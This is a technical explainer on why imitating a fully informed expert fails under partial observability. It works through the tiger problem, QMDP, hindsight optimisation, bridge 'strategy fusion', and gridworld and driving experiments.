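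In the problem of Kaelbling et al., the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and the game continues. The agent does best to open a door once it has a lead of two, meaning it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, because further listening delays the next prize. If the game ended with the first door, the agent should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2. Kaelbling et al. also found that the agent should wait for a lead of five when listening is right only 65% of the time. The imitator's policy is the same in all these cases. Vuorio and colleagues use the same prize and penalty, but listening is always right. Without discounting, the imitator again earns −45, compared with 9 for an agent that listens once.

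### A loss with nothing to look at

The last column of the table shows a second problem. Even with free sounds, the imitator earns less than an agent that simply opens the better door, because it still chooses the worse one some of the time. If $V^*$ is the best value when looking is allowed, $V_0$ the best value without looking, and $J(\bar\pi)$ what the imitator earns, the total loss is

$$V^*-J(\bar\pi)=\underbrace{(V^*-V_0)}_{\text{never looking}}+\underbrace{(V_0-J(\bar\pi))}_{\text{choosing badly without looking}}.$$

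In both tiger problems, the second part is zero at the start, since the two doors are equally good guesses.

Proposition 3.1 of *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* gives an example where the whole loss is in the second part. The problem has one step, two states, two actions and no opportunity to look. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, action 2 earns a smaller reward $\epsilon$ in state 2, and the other two combinations earn nothing. The expert takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

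The learner gets one observation before it acts. In state 2, a signal reveals the state with probability $\kappa$. In all other cases, including every case of state 1, the learner sees the same ambiguous signal. The starting probabilities are such that the two states are equally likely after the ambiguous signal. The imitator then takes each action half the time and earns $(1+\epsilon)/4$. The best choice is always action 1, which earns $1/2$. Since the ambiguous signal occurs with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the imitator's overall loss is at least

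$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\kappa)}{4}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the ambiguous signal appears two-thirds of the time. When it does, the imitator earns 0.3 instead of 0.5, so it loses about 0.13 overall, which is above the formula's lower bound of 0.1.

The proposition holds for any policy that collects the training data, and for the usual *f-divergences*, a family of measures of mismatch that includes forward KL. It adds to the theorem of Arora and colleagues by showing that an imitator can do badly in a task where looking is impossible, and that this happens because it copies how *often* each action is right and ignores how much reward each one gives. In this example, action 1 is right as often as action 2 but gives five times the reward.

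The loss disappears when $\kappa=1$, because the observation then always reveals the state. The paper generalises this to a *deterministic filter condition*, under which the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. The first observation must also reveal the starting state. The learner's belief is then always certain, so the learner, like the expert, gains nothing from gathering information, and copying the expert works.

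Another example from Arora and colleagues contains both kinds of loss. A drone searches a grid of nine cells for a car and gets a reward of 100 for reaching it. The drone starts in the centre, and the car is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. Each move has a penalty of 1, and climbing to see the whole grid has a penalty of 2. The flight ends when the drone returns to the centre or its penalties total more than 5. A drone that climbs first scores 96 on average. A planner that chooses each move by averaging over the solutions for known car positions scores 34.125. Arora and colleagues report the difference of 61.875 as the loss.

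But a drone can earn much more than 34.125 without climbing. If it moves to the edge of the grid and follows the edge round, it can check six cells before the flight ends and earns about 70.6. Not climbing therefore accounts for at most 25.4 of the loss. The remaining 36.5 or more comes from searching badly.

### Looking, waiting and hedging

An informed expert has no reason to demonstrate three useful behaviours: looking, waiting for information that will arrive anyway, and hedging.

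Waiting for information reduces the discounted reward. Suppose that in the exact tiger problem nobody can listen, but the tiger will certainly roar after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits for the roar earns $0.99^5\times100\approx95$. The expert already knows which door is safe, so it opens that door immediately and earns 100 instead of 95. The imitator also opens a door immediately, but it has to choose at random and earns 50 on average. If both doors stay locked until the roar, the expert has to wait too, so the imitator also waits, hears the roar, and loses nothing by imitating.

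*Hedging* gathers no information. Suppose an agent in the classic tiger problem can't listen, but can walk away with nothing. Walking away is the best policy, since it earns 0 while a guess earns −45 on average. An expert who can see the tiger always takes the prize of 10 instead of walking away, so the imitator guesses. The same happens on the frozen lake. A hedging action isn't the best action in any state, so an optimal expert gives it zero probability and the support argument applies directly.

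A good hedge can also change what information is worth. In the classic tiger problem, if the agent has to open a door, hearing one sound raises its expected reward from −45 to −6.5, so the sound is worth 38.5. If the agent can walk away instead, one sound is worth nothing, because it should walk away whatever it hears. But two sounds together are worth about 5.0, more than the 2 units of reward the agent gives up to hear them. They agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent can then open a door for an average reward of 6.7. An agent that evaluates only the next observation would therefore not listen, even though listening twice would raise its expected reward. Krause and Guestrin similarly warn that methods that choose observations one at a time have no performance guarantee in general.

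### When the expert looks anyway

The support argument assumes that looking gives the expert no benefit besides information. If looking has another benefit, the expert may look for that reason, and the imitator can learn to look too.

The simplest case is a task that rewards observations directly. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, train a policy to choose where to take measurements. Their expert has the full map of the world and computes which locations would be most informative. It already knows where things are, but it still demonstrates good sensing because collecting measurements is the task. Choudhury and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal for problems where measurements have diminishing returns. For tasks that don't reward observations, Arora and colleagues suggest changing the reward so that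 gathering information increases it.

An action can also reveal information as a by-product. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, agree that an informed expert "never needs to explore", and that a student cloned from its trajectories picks a door at random. But the expert does open doors, and a student that copies this and finds an empty room learns that the goal is elsewhere.

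The calculation above assumed that $V_E(s)$ was not negative. If it is negative, an expert may look just to delay a penalty. Suppose the expert faces an unavoidable penalty of 150, the discount factor is 0.99, and each look gives a reward of −1. If the expert looks once before taking the penalty, its total is $-1-0.99\times150=-149.5$, which is slightly better than −150. The expert therefore keeps looking for as long as it can, although it learns nothing.

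Finally, real experts are not optimal. A common model, which Vuorio and colleagues also use, makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. Here $Q$ is what the expert earns if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ sets how random the expert is. In the exact tiger problem, $Q$ is 100 for the safe door and 99 for listening. With $\alpha=1$, the expert listens about 27% of the time. Its imitator does the same and earns about 63 instead of 50.

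This helps only when the penalty for looking is small relative to the expert's randomness. If the penalty for listening were 5, the expert would listen less than 1% of the time. The value of the information to the learner still has no effect on how often the expert listens. Raising the prize from 100 to a million would give the learner far more to gain from listening, but with a penalty of 1, the expert would still listen 27% of the time.

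Language models are random experts of this kind. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) took 698 web-style searches that an agent had made while answering questions, and had a teacher model score each one with and without the relevant fact in its prompt. To see which searches were useful, they hid the passages supporting the fact from the search results and checked whether the student's final answers got worse. The answers got worse for 396 searches. For 251 of these, or 63.4%, giving the teacher the fact lowered its score.

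Giving the teacher the answer usually lowered its score for a search that the student needed, but in more than a third of cases it did not. The score is the average log-probability of the words in the search, so some of the change may come from the teacher assigning higher probability to a differently worded search rather than to not searching.

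## Planners that average over fully informed solutions

Planning researchers ran into a similar problem in the 1990s, without any imitation. They often faced a POMDP that was too hard to solve but easy when fully observed, so they solved the fully observed version and averaged the results over the belief. These planners average the informed expert's *values*, meaning the total reward it can expect after each action, while an imitator averages its actions, and this difference leads to different mistakes.

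### QMDP and hindsight optimisation

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a planner called *QMDP*. Let $Q_E(s,a)$ be the total reward the informed expert expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. QMDP chooses

$$a_{\text{QMDP}}=\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_E(s,a).$$

A standard MDP method computes $Q_E$ once, in advance. While acting, the planner only updates its belief and takes one weighted average per action.

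QMDP's weakness is that $Q_E$ includes the reward from all the expert's later decisions, which the expert makes knowing the state. QMDP therefore treats the state as uncertain only for the current step and scores every later step as if the agent will be able to see the state. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, note that such a planner doesn't act to gain information, yet often works well. Arora and colleagues suggest that it works well when the actions that earn reward also bring in the information the agent needs.

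*Hindsight optimisation* goes further than QMDP by assuming that the agent will also know how future chance events turn out. The planner samples many possible futures, with every random outcome fixed, and finds the best plan for each one. It then picks the first action with the highest average result. Suppose you can take 8 now, or enter a game in which you call a coin before the flip and win 10 if you are right. QMDP correctly values entering at 5 and takes the 8. Hindsight optimisation values entering at 10, because in every sampled future the best plan is to enter and make the right call. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) reports that the method beat several other planners on many problems, and gives both conditions under which it is sure to be effective at reaching a goal and examples where it goes wrong.

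Both methods err on the side of optimism. If $V^*(b)$ is the best value an agent with belief $b$ can really achieve, and $V_E(s)$ is what the informed expert earns from state $s$, then

$$V^*(b)\;\le\;\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q_E(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_s b(s)\,V_E(s).$$

The middle term is QMDP's estimate, where the agent must pick one action for all states. In the right-hand term, it may pick a different action in each state.

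An overestimate like this is still useful for checking a policy, because a policy that earns nearly as much as the upper bound must be close to optimal. *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, 2017) tightens the bound by penalizing the planner for using information that a real agent would not have. In the exact tiger problem, the safe door gives a reward of 100, the other door gives 0, and listening subtracts 1 and is always right. A planner that sees the tiger gets 100 by opening the safe door at once, but an agent without that knowledge would average 50, so a penalty of 50 reduces the planner's total to 50. If the planner listens first, it gets 99 with no penalty, because a real agent would also know which door is safe by then. The planner therefore does best by listening, and the bound falls from 100 to the true value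 of 99. In general, setting the penalties exactly requires the optimal value function, which nobody has for a hard problem, so the paper uses approximations. In its tests on robot navigation and telecommunications, this shrank the gap between the upper bound and the best known policy by as much as 85%.

### Averaging over clairvoyance in card games

In bridge, each player sees only some of the cards. A program can deal with this by imagining many ways the hidden cards might lie, solving each one with all the cards face up, and averaging the results. Game researchers call this *averaging over clairvoyance*. *GIB* (2011) describes a bridge program of the same name that originally chose every card this way:

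1. Deal the unseen cards at random, consistent with the bidding and the play so far. GIB usually makes 50 such deals.
2. For each card it could play and each deal, work out the final score if everyone could see all the cards from then on.
3. Play the card with the highest total score.

The paper illustrates the flaw with a missing queen, which either opponent is equally likely to hold. The program needs a certain number of tricks and has four ways to play:

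- Line A works if West has the queen.
- Line B works if East has it.
- Line C puts off the guess until later.
- Line D works wherever the queen is.

The averages are correct for A and B, which each get a success rate of one half, and for D, which gets 1. But C also gets 1, because in each imagined deal the queen is visible by the time the program has to guess. In reality, C only delays a guess that is right half the time. Since C and D have the same score, the program chooses between them at random and succeeds 75% of the time, although D would always have worked.

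Frank and Basin (1996) call this error *strategy fusion* in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*. After line C, the face-up solver plays to capture West's queen in some deals and East's in others. A real player can't tell those deals apart and has to play the same way in all of them. The average therefore mixes results from two strategies that no player can follow at once.

They identify a second error, *non-locality*, which occurs only in games with opponents. An opponent who knows where the queen is may steer the game towards some positions. Reaching a position is then evidence about the cards, which a program misses if it evaluates each position separately.

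An action imitator does worse than GIB on the same deal. Suppose an expert who can see the queen picks at random among the lines that work, which are A, C and D when West has the queen and B, C and D when East has it. The imitator then plays A and B with probability 1/6 each and C and D with probability 1/3 each, and succeeds two-thirds of the time.

Line D ties with C on average value here because an informed player loses nothing by playing it. If D gave up one trick that an informed player could have won, it would be a true hedging action. The expert would never play it, and GIB would strictly prefer C. GIB and a policy that imitates the expert would then each succeed only half the time. Averaging values therefore doesn't reliably lead an agent to hedge when it can also delay the decision.

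Matthew Ginsberg tested his bridge program, GIB, on 180 deals from a commercial teaching program. GIB succeeded on 100 of them and a rival program on 33. Some of GIB's mistakes were failures to gather information, but most were failures to combine several chances the way line D combines them. These deals exaggerate the problem, since each was built to teach a lesson and the teaching program could rearrange the defenders' cards to punish a mistake. On ordinary deals GIB played at about the level of a human expert, and competing programs switched to similar methods.

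*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, 1998) compared search methods on another set of bridge problems. Averaging over sampled deals solved 66% of them, and a search method called payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%. The latter also found five errors in the expert text that supplied the problems.

### Averaging values instead of actions

The exact tiger problem shows how the two kinds of average differ. The table adds two actions to the original three: leaving with a guaranteed reward of 80, and waiting, which has a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted, and the last column assumes an expert that opens the safe door at once. The expert's value for an action is the total reward it gets by taking that action and then acting optimally.

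| Action | Expert's value, tiger left | Expert's value, tiger right | QMDP's score | Imitator's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Open right door | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Listen | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Take 80 and leave | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With only the two doors and listening available, QMDP listens, then opens the safe door and earns 99, compared with the action imitator's 50. If the agent can't listen but can take 80 and leave, QMDP takes the 80, while the imitator still guesses.

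However, QMDP chooses listening only because it delays the choice of door, and the method assumes that the agent will know the right door by then. Listening would still score 99 even if the agent could hear nothing.

The wait action shows this. Waiting postpones the choice as well as listening does and has no penalty, so it scores 100 and QMDP waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so QMDP keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't help, since waiting then scores 99 and listening 98. The imitator still opens a door at random and earns 50, so averaging actions works better than averaging values in this version.

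Arora and colleagues say that QMDP and hindsight optimisation never listen in this problem, but their own formula gives the scores in the table. They report that the formula gives opening a door as the best action, with an estimated value of 100. That figure is the average of the best result in each state, the right-hand term in the inequality above, which allows the agent to open a different door in each state. Committing to one door scores 50, and listening scores 99. Their theorem on how much an agent loses by never looking does hold for methods that choose only among actions an informed expert would take, including action imitators.

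Their conclusion is right for their other example, the drone that can climb to find a car. QMDP compares how much each action would delay a drone that already knew where the car was. Setting off in an arbitrary direction would add 1.5 moves on average, because the drone may have to go round the edge of the grid to reach the car, while climbing would add 2. QMDP therefore sets off without climbing, but it would climb first if climbing added only 1.

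When listening is unreliable, QMDP's optimism can make it listen too much. In the classic tiger problem, the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, $-100$ for opening the tiger's door and $-1$ for listening. Suppose the game ends once a door is opened and there is no discounting. QMDP scores listening at $-1+10=9$ whatever the current belief, so it opens a door only when the expected reward is above 9, which requires about 99% confidence that the door is safe.

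If listening is accurate 85% of the time, QMDP listens until it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, which happens to be optimal. At 65% accuracy, the best policy waits for a lead of four and earns about −9.8. QMDP waits for a lead of eight and earns about −17.1, because at every step it assumes that one more sound will reveal the true state. The action imitator earns −45 in both cases.

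A planner can avoid these errors by using the informed expert's values only as a first estimate. In the exact problem with a free wait and a discount factor of 0.99, suppose a planner first values the initial belief at 100, then recalculates that value from its own estimates of what follows each action. Waiting leads back to the same belief, so the estimate falls to 99 and then to 98.01. Waiting is then worth only about 97.0, while listening is worth 98, so the planner listens.

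In *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, Shani studies a planner that corrects its estimates in this way over many simulated runs. The initial estimates affect how long this takes. Estimates that average over known states assign no value to observations the agent will need to make later in the plan. With Shani's alternative, which accounts for these observations, the planner needed about a tenth as many runs. The benefit was largest on problems that require a lot of information gathering.

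### Imitators that learn the expert's values

A learner can also imitate the expert's values instead of its actions. The expert then supplies its *cost-to-go*, the total cost it would incur after a given action (or equivalently its total reward), rather than a label for the best action. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe algorithm extends DAgger in this way.

If the learner predicts $Q_E(s,a)$ from its history by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the average over the states that the history leaves possible:

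$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,Q_E(s,a).$$

When the weights match the learner's belief, this equals QMDP's score, so a learner that picks the action with the highest prediction has learned to behave like QMDP. Arora and colleagues explain that training for this is appealing because averaging over a large set of states while the agent is acting takes a lot of computation, and a trained network does it implicitly.

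Such a learner accounts for how bad each mistake is, which the cross-entropy loss does not measure. It can choose a guaranteed 80 over a gamble on 100, because the expert's values for the gamble include the bad outcome. It can also learn to delay. In the version of the exact tiger problem where nobody can listen but the tiger roars after five steps, the value learner waits for the roar, while an action imitator opens a door at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value learner scores waiting at 99 and opening a door at 50.

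But the value learner still gives information no credit. For a look that costs $c$ and leaves the state unchanged, its score and the true value are

$$\underbrace{-c+\gamma\sum_s b(s)\,V_E(s)}_{\text{learner's score}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-c+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b)\,V^*(b^o)}_{\text{true value}}.$$

Only the true value depends on the observation $o$, so the learner gives a perfect sensor and a broken one the same score if they carry the same penalty, and it scores the broken one higher if its penalty is slightly smaller. If the agent can wait without a penalty and without changing the state, waiting always scores exactly $c$ more than looking, so the learner never looks.

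Value imitation also needs more from the expert than recorded demonstrations, which contain only the actions the expert took and not the value of listening. Someone has to compute that value, usually with a simulator or a trained value function.

### Experts rewarded for finding things out

Choudhury and colleagues use value imitation in their measurement task, where gathering information is the goal. A robot moves among sensing locations in an unknown world, and each measurement uncovers something, such as part of an object's surface. Its reward at each step is the amount it newly uncovers, as a fraction of what it could uncover by visiting every location. During training, a *clairvoyant oracle* has the complete map and computes how much reward the robot could still collect after moving to each location. The robot learns to choose the location with the highest average value, given its measurements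 so far.

In the tiger problem, what the agent hears earns no reward in any state, so averaging over the states gives listening no value of its own. Here, a measurement earns reward on every map where it uncovers something, and the average includes that reward. The robot learns, for example, that a doorway usually leads to a lot of unseen surface. If the robot were instead learning to avoid obstacles, which Choudhury and colleagues say the same framework can handle, a measurement would have no value to the oracle.

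Even in the mapping task, the oracle values a measurement for what it uncovers, not for how it could guide later ones. Suppose one of three rooms contains ten objects and the other two contain one each, and the robot has time for two visits. It can use one of them to read a sign that names the best room. An oracle that knows the map can collect 11 objects by visiting the best room and one other, in either order, but only 10 if it reads the sign first. A robot that imitates these values skips the sign and visits two rooms at random, which yields 8 objects on average, while reading the sign first would yield 10.

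This doesn't contradict Choudhury and colleagues' proof that their policy is near-optimal for some problems. The proof requires *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the expected gain from visiting a location never rises as the robot learns more. The example violates this condition, because a room's expected gain rises from 4 objects to 10 if the robot reads the sign and it names that room. The condition also fails when the robot has a limited travel budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case either.

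If the task doesn't reward information, a designer can add a reward for it. Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, change the fully observed problem so that the expert earns extra reward for actions that reduce uncertainty about the state, then average the expert's values as QMDP does. They report near-optimal results on test problems where QMDP clearly fails, and results no worse than QMDP's where QMDP already does well. But the bonus is only a proxy for the value of information, because it rewards reducing uncertainty even when the agent would act the same way whatever it found out.

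## Crossings with a hidden hazard

The averaging result describes a perfect imitator, and a trained network could do better or worse. Warrington and colleagues trained a network on Frozen Lake, a small version of the lake crossing. The agent cannot look for the weak ice, so the behaviour missing from the demonstrations is hedging.

### Frozen Lake

The lake is a grid of 25 squares. One of the nine interior squares, chosen at random in each episode, has weak ice. The agent can move in the four compass directions. Each move gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20, and stepping on the weak ice gives −100. The paper's second gridworld, Tiger Door, uses the same rewards but adds a button that reveals what is hidden.

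The expert receives a short list of numbers that includes the position of the weak ice, while the learner receives a 42-by-42-pixel image that shows everything except the weak ice. Warrington and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000 steps, and then used DAgger to train the learner to imitate it. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

The expert earned 10.66 on average. The learner settled almost immediately on walking straight across, and earned −26.6. Walking round the lake earns 4.

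The paper doesn't show where these three numbers come from, but a simple reconstruction reproduces them. Suppose the grid is five squares by five, with the agent starting in the middle of one side and the goal in the middle of the opposite side.

- **Straight across** takes four moves and earns $20-8=12$ if the ice holds. The route uses three of the nine interior squares, so the weak ice is on it with probability 1/3.
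- **The expert** walks straight across when the line is safe. Otherwise it crosses along a neighbouring row, which takes six moves and earns 8. Its average is $\tfrac23\times12+\tfrac13\times8\approx10.67$.
- **Round the edge** takes eight moves and always earns 4.
- **A learner that always walks straight** earns 12 two-thirds of the time. In the other third it falls in after one, two or three moves. If that ends the episode, it earns −104 on average, and its overall average is $\tfrac23\times12-\tfrac13\times104\approx-26.67$.

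All three results match the reported scores except in the last digit. On this layout the expert earns 37.3 more than the imitator. Of this, 6.7 comes from knowing where the ice is, and no learner could close that part of the gap. The imitator loses the other 30.7 by imitating the expert instead of walking round.

The hedge, going round the edge, begins with a step along the shore. The expert sometimes takes that step too, when the weak ice is directly ahead. But it never takes the next step, on to the corner, because from its new position it can reach the goal in five moves by crossing the ice, wherever the weak square is, while going by the corner takes seven. An imitator therefore loses a hedge that needs several actions in a row if the expert never takes one of them.

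A policy that exactly averaged the expert's actions would do slightly worse than the trained learner. It would copy the expert's sidesteps without the information about when they help, and a sidestep makes the walk longer and can lead over more untested squares. On the reconstructed layout, such a policy earns no more than about −30, however the expert chooses between equally short routes. A learner that always goes straight earns the reported −26.6, so the network seems to have kept only the expert's most common action.

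The size of the penalty does not affect the imitator's route. Walking straight is better than walking round only if the penalty for weak ice is below 8. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, the expert would take the same routes, so the imitator would still walk straight across and earn about −327.

The learner can lose this much even if it rarely disagrees with the expert. If the expert sidesteps only when the next square is weak, a learner that always goes straight matches its first move eight times out of nine. Warrington and colleagues prove that imitation yields an optimal policy if the learner can reproduce every optimal expert's actions exactly, a condition they call *identifiability*. They point out that if the match is even slightly imperfect, the learner's reward can be arbitrarily low.

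Two further experiments in the paper help identify the cause. When the image showed the weak ice, the same imitation method learned to perform as well as the expert, so the network could process the images and represent the policy. Reinforcement learning given only the agent's position quickly found the way round, so the safe route could be learned without knowing where the weak ice was. Reinforcement learning from the images did not learn this route within the training budget, but it was learned by Warrington and colleagues' method, which keeps adjusting the expert to suit the learner.

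Averaging the expert's values instead of its actions would keep the agent off the ice, but on the reconstructed layout the agent would never reach the goal. Stepping onto the ice from the start scores about −1.6, while stepping along the shore scores 8, because the expert could finish safely from there. At the next square, continuing towards the corner scores 6, while stepping back scores about 8.7, because the expert could then choose the best route from the start. If every move must change its position, the agent walks back and forth on the shore until the 200-step limit and earns −400. The agent fails in the same way in the tiger problem when waiting is free.

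### Waiting at a crossing

In the lake example, the expert never takes the safe route. But an informed expert does sometimes wait, because waiting can be useful even to someone who learns nothing from it.

Suppose a robot arrives at a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.2. It can cross at once, for a reward of 10 if the way is clear and −100 if it is blocked. Or it can wait, which reduces its total reward by 1 and reveals whether the way is clear. After waiting, it can either cross with the same rewards or stay put for a reward of 0.

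The informed expert crosses at once when the way is clear. When the way is blocked it waits and then stays put, since waiting is the only alternative to crossing. It therefore waits on one occasion in five. The imitator cannot tell these occasions apart when it arrives, so it waits with probability 0.2 whether or not the way is blocked. Its expected reward is

$$0.8\times\underbrace{(0.8\times10-0.2\times100)}_{\text{crosses at once: }-12}\;+\;0.2\times\underbrace{(-1+0.8\times10)}_{\text{waits first: }7}\;=\;-8.2.$$

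A robot that always waits earns 7, which is only slightly less than the expert's 7.8.

So imitators do sometimes wait. An imitator waits as often as the expert does on average across the states consistent with its history. If the chance of a blockage is $p$, the imitator waits with probability $p$. Always waiting is the best policy for any $p$ above 0.01, and the imitator falls short of it by $(1-p)(100p-1)$.

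| Chance of a blockage | How often the imitator waits | Imitator's reward | Reward for always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −8.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −20.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 80% | −14.8 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 95% | −5.2 | −0.5 |

The imitator waits more often as a blockage becomes more likely, not as it becomes less certain whether there is one. It is most uncertain when the chance of a blockage is 0.5, where it waits half the time and its loss is near its maximum. At 0.05 and 0.95 it is equally close to certain, but it hardly ever waits at 0.05 and almost always waits at 0.95.

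If we also let the robot stay put for a reward of 0 as soon as it arrives, the expert no longer waits. When the way is blocked, it stays put immediately to avoid the penalty for waiting. The imitator therefore never waits either. It crosses four times in five, stays put otherwise, and earns an average of −9.6, while waiting first would still earn 7. Waiting is now a purely informative action, so the support argument applies to it.

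The figure of −8.2 also assumes that the imitator knows what to do after waiting. On-policy imitation can teach this, because the learner sometimes waits at a clear crossing and the expert then tells it to cross. Behaviour cloning may not, because whenever the expert waits in its own trajectories, the crossing is blocked and the expert stays put. The data therefore contain no example of waiting and then finding the way clear. A learner that learned to always stay put after waiting would never use the information it had waited for, and would earn −9.8.

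### A child behind a parked truck

Warrington and colleagues also tested imitation in the driving simulator CARLA. A car has to pass a parked truck. In half of the trials, a child runs out from behind the truck, at a speed that varies between trials.

The learner sees greyscale images from a camera at the front of the car, and the truck hides the child until the child emerges. The expert is a hand-written controller that works from six numbers describing the whole scene, including the child's position and speed. It slows down as it approaches the truck if there is a child, and otherwise drives past at the speed limit.

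A driver who can't see behind the truck should slow down every time, to be able to stop or swerve if a child appears. The expert slows down in only half of the trials. In this respect the scenario is closer to the waiting example than to Frozen Lake, because the demonstrations include the cautious behaviour, but only when the expert knows it is needed.

Steering, throttle and braking are continuous here, so an imitator can either slow down in half of its trials or settle on a response between slowing down and maintaining speed. Whether that intermediate response is safe depends on how much time the car has to stop. According to Warrington and colleagues, the learner accelerates towards the truck and starts to brake only when it sees the child, which may be too late.

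Warrington and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds. The imitator learned quickly but settled on a policy that often hit the child. The collision rate is plotted without an exact figure, but it can't exceed 50% because half of the trials have no child. When the learner received the expert's six numbers instead of camera images, imitation soon produced a nearly optimal driver. This change gave the learner all of the expert's information, but it also removed the need to interpret pixels. Warrington and colleagues' method of adjusting the expert avoided the collisions using the same camera images, which suggests that the difficulty of interpreting them was not the main problem.

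In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in ordinary simulated traffic. They started with a widely used CARLA expert that reacts to vehicles and pedestrians the student's sensors can't detect. They modified it to ignore road users outside the student's camera view and to drive more cautiously where the student would be unsure. For example, it slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning at a junction.

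They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. On a benchmark of two-kilometre routes, the student's average score over three training runs rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The expert scored 73 both before and after the changes, so the student improved although its teacher drove no better overall. On a second benchmark, with routes of about 150 metres, the student improved only from 83.6 to 84.9.

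Slowing down in heavy rain is a hedging action. The original expert didn't need it, because it knew where other vehicles were regardless of the rain. The new expert slows down anyway, in conditions the student can recognise, so the student can learn when to do it. The comparison includes both this caution and the removal of reactions to hidden road users, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

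### Lava in the dark

None of these tasks offers the learner an action whose only benefit is information. Weihs and colleagues added such an action to Lava Crossing, a gridworld in which the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Rivers of lava run across the grid, with at least one safe path through them. Stepping on lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The expert knows the whole map and always follows the shortest path, while the learner sees a seven-by-seven area of squares.

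In the base version, the grid is 25 squares by 25 with ten rivers, and the best form of pure imitation scores 0.88 out of 1. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus the fraction of the allowed time it used. Since the limit is 2,500 steps and a direct route takes a few dozen, a score of 0.88 means the learner reaches the goal in roughly nine episodes out of ten. The expert's knowledge of the rest of the map therefore does little harm to the learner's performance.

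This result comes from training on trajectories that the expert controlled. DAgger scored only 0.14 on the same task, probably because the learner's own early attempts soon ended in lava, giving it little practice with the later parts of the route. On-policy training has an advantage only if the learner survives long enough to reach the situations it needs to learn about.

In the other two versions, the learner's observation is all zeros until it uses a light switch, an extra action that restores its normal view of the surrounding squares. The *one-time switch* keeps the lights on for the rest of the episode. The *faulty switch* lights the grid for a single step, after which the learner has to use it again. The expert never uses the switch because its actions don't depend on the light.

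Pure imitation scored 0.02 with the faulty switch and 0 with the one-time switch. Both tasks use smaller grids than the base version (9 by 9 with four rivers, and 15 by 15 with seven), so size does not explain the drop. In the dark, the expert still labels every step with the right move, but the learner can't see the gaps in the lava that make that move right. Weihs and colleagues write that the learner has "no cue for trying the switch action".

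Using the switch would barely reduce the learner's reward. On the 15 by 15 grid, the time limit is 900 steps, so a single use lowers the final reward by about 0.001, and the one-time switch needs only one use. With the faulty switch, lighting the grid before every move would only double the length of the learner's route.

Pure imitation does less badly with the same switches when mistakes are harmless. Weihs and colleagues also tested a version with walls instead of lava, where an agent that walks into an obstacle only loses time. In this version, pure imitation scored 0.96 with the lights on, 0.17 with the faulty switch and 0.11 with the one-time switch. An imitator that wanders in the dark will sometimes reach the goal by luck if nothing on the way can end the episode.

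For each method, Weihs and colleagues trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings and reported the expected score of the best of ten, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a score of 0 for imitation. Reinforcement learning alone also failed, scoring 0.01 with the faulty switch and 0 in both the one-time switch version and the base version, where the lights are always on. It gets no reward until it first reaches the goal, and random moves nearly always end in lava before that.

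Weihs and colleagues compared 15 methods, and only their own, ADVISOR, solved both dark lava tasks, with scores of 0.77 and 0.8. ADVISOR relies on imitation where the learner can predict the expert's action and on reinforcement learning elsewhere. It succeeded only when it did not start with a phase of pure imitation.

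## Choosing between doors

The dark lava grids tested an informative action inside a maze that was already hard to cross. Two simpler tasks show more clearly what an imitator loses. The imitator fails to look before choosing in Tiger Door, and it passes over a safe option in Poisoned Doors, where there is nothing to look at.

### Tiger Door

Tiger Door, the second gridworld of Warrington and colleagues, turns the tiger problem into a small maze. The path forks, with the goal at one end and the hazard at the other, and the two swap places at random between episodes. As on Frozen Lake, the rewards are −2 for each move, 20 for the goal and −100 for the hazard. A button off the direct route reveals which end has the goal.

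The expert earns 6, the imitator −54, and an agent that presses the button first earns 2. A direct route of seven moves accounts for all three figures:

- **The expert** earns $20-7\times2=6$.
- **The imitator** walks to one end without knowing what is there. It earns 6 if it finds the goal and $-100-14=-114$ if it finds the hazard, so it averages $\tfrac12\times6-\tfrac12\times114=-54$.
- **Pressing the button** adds two moves, which cost 4, and leaves $6-4=2$.

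Warrington and colleagues also built a version in which the goal is one move away. In this version, the expert's return is $20-2=18$ and the imitator's average return is $\tfrac12\times18-\tfrac12\times102=-42$, again matching the reported results.

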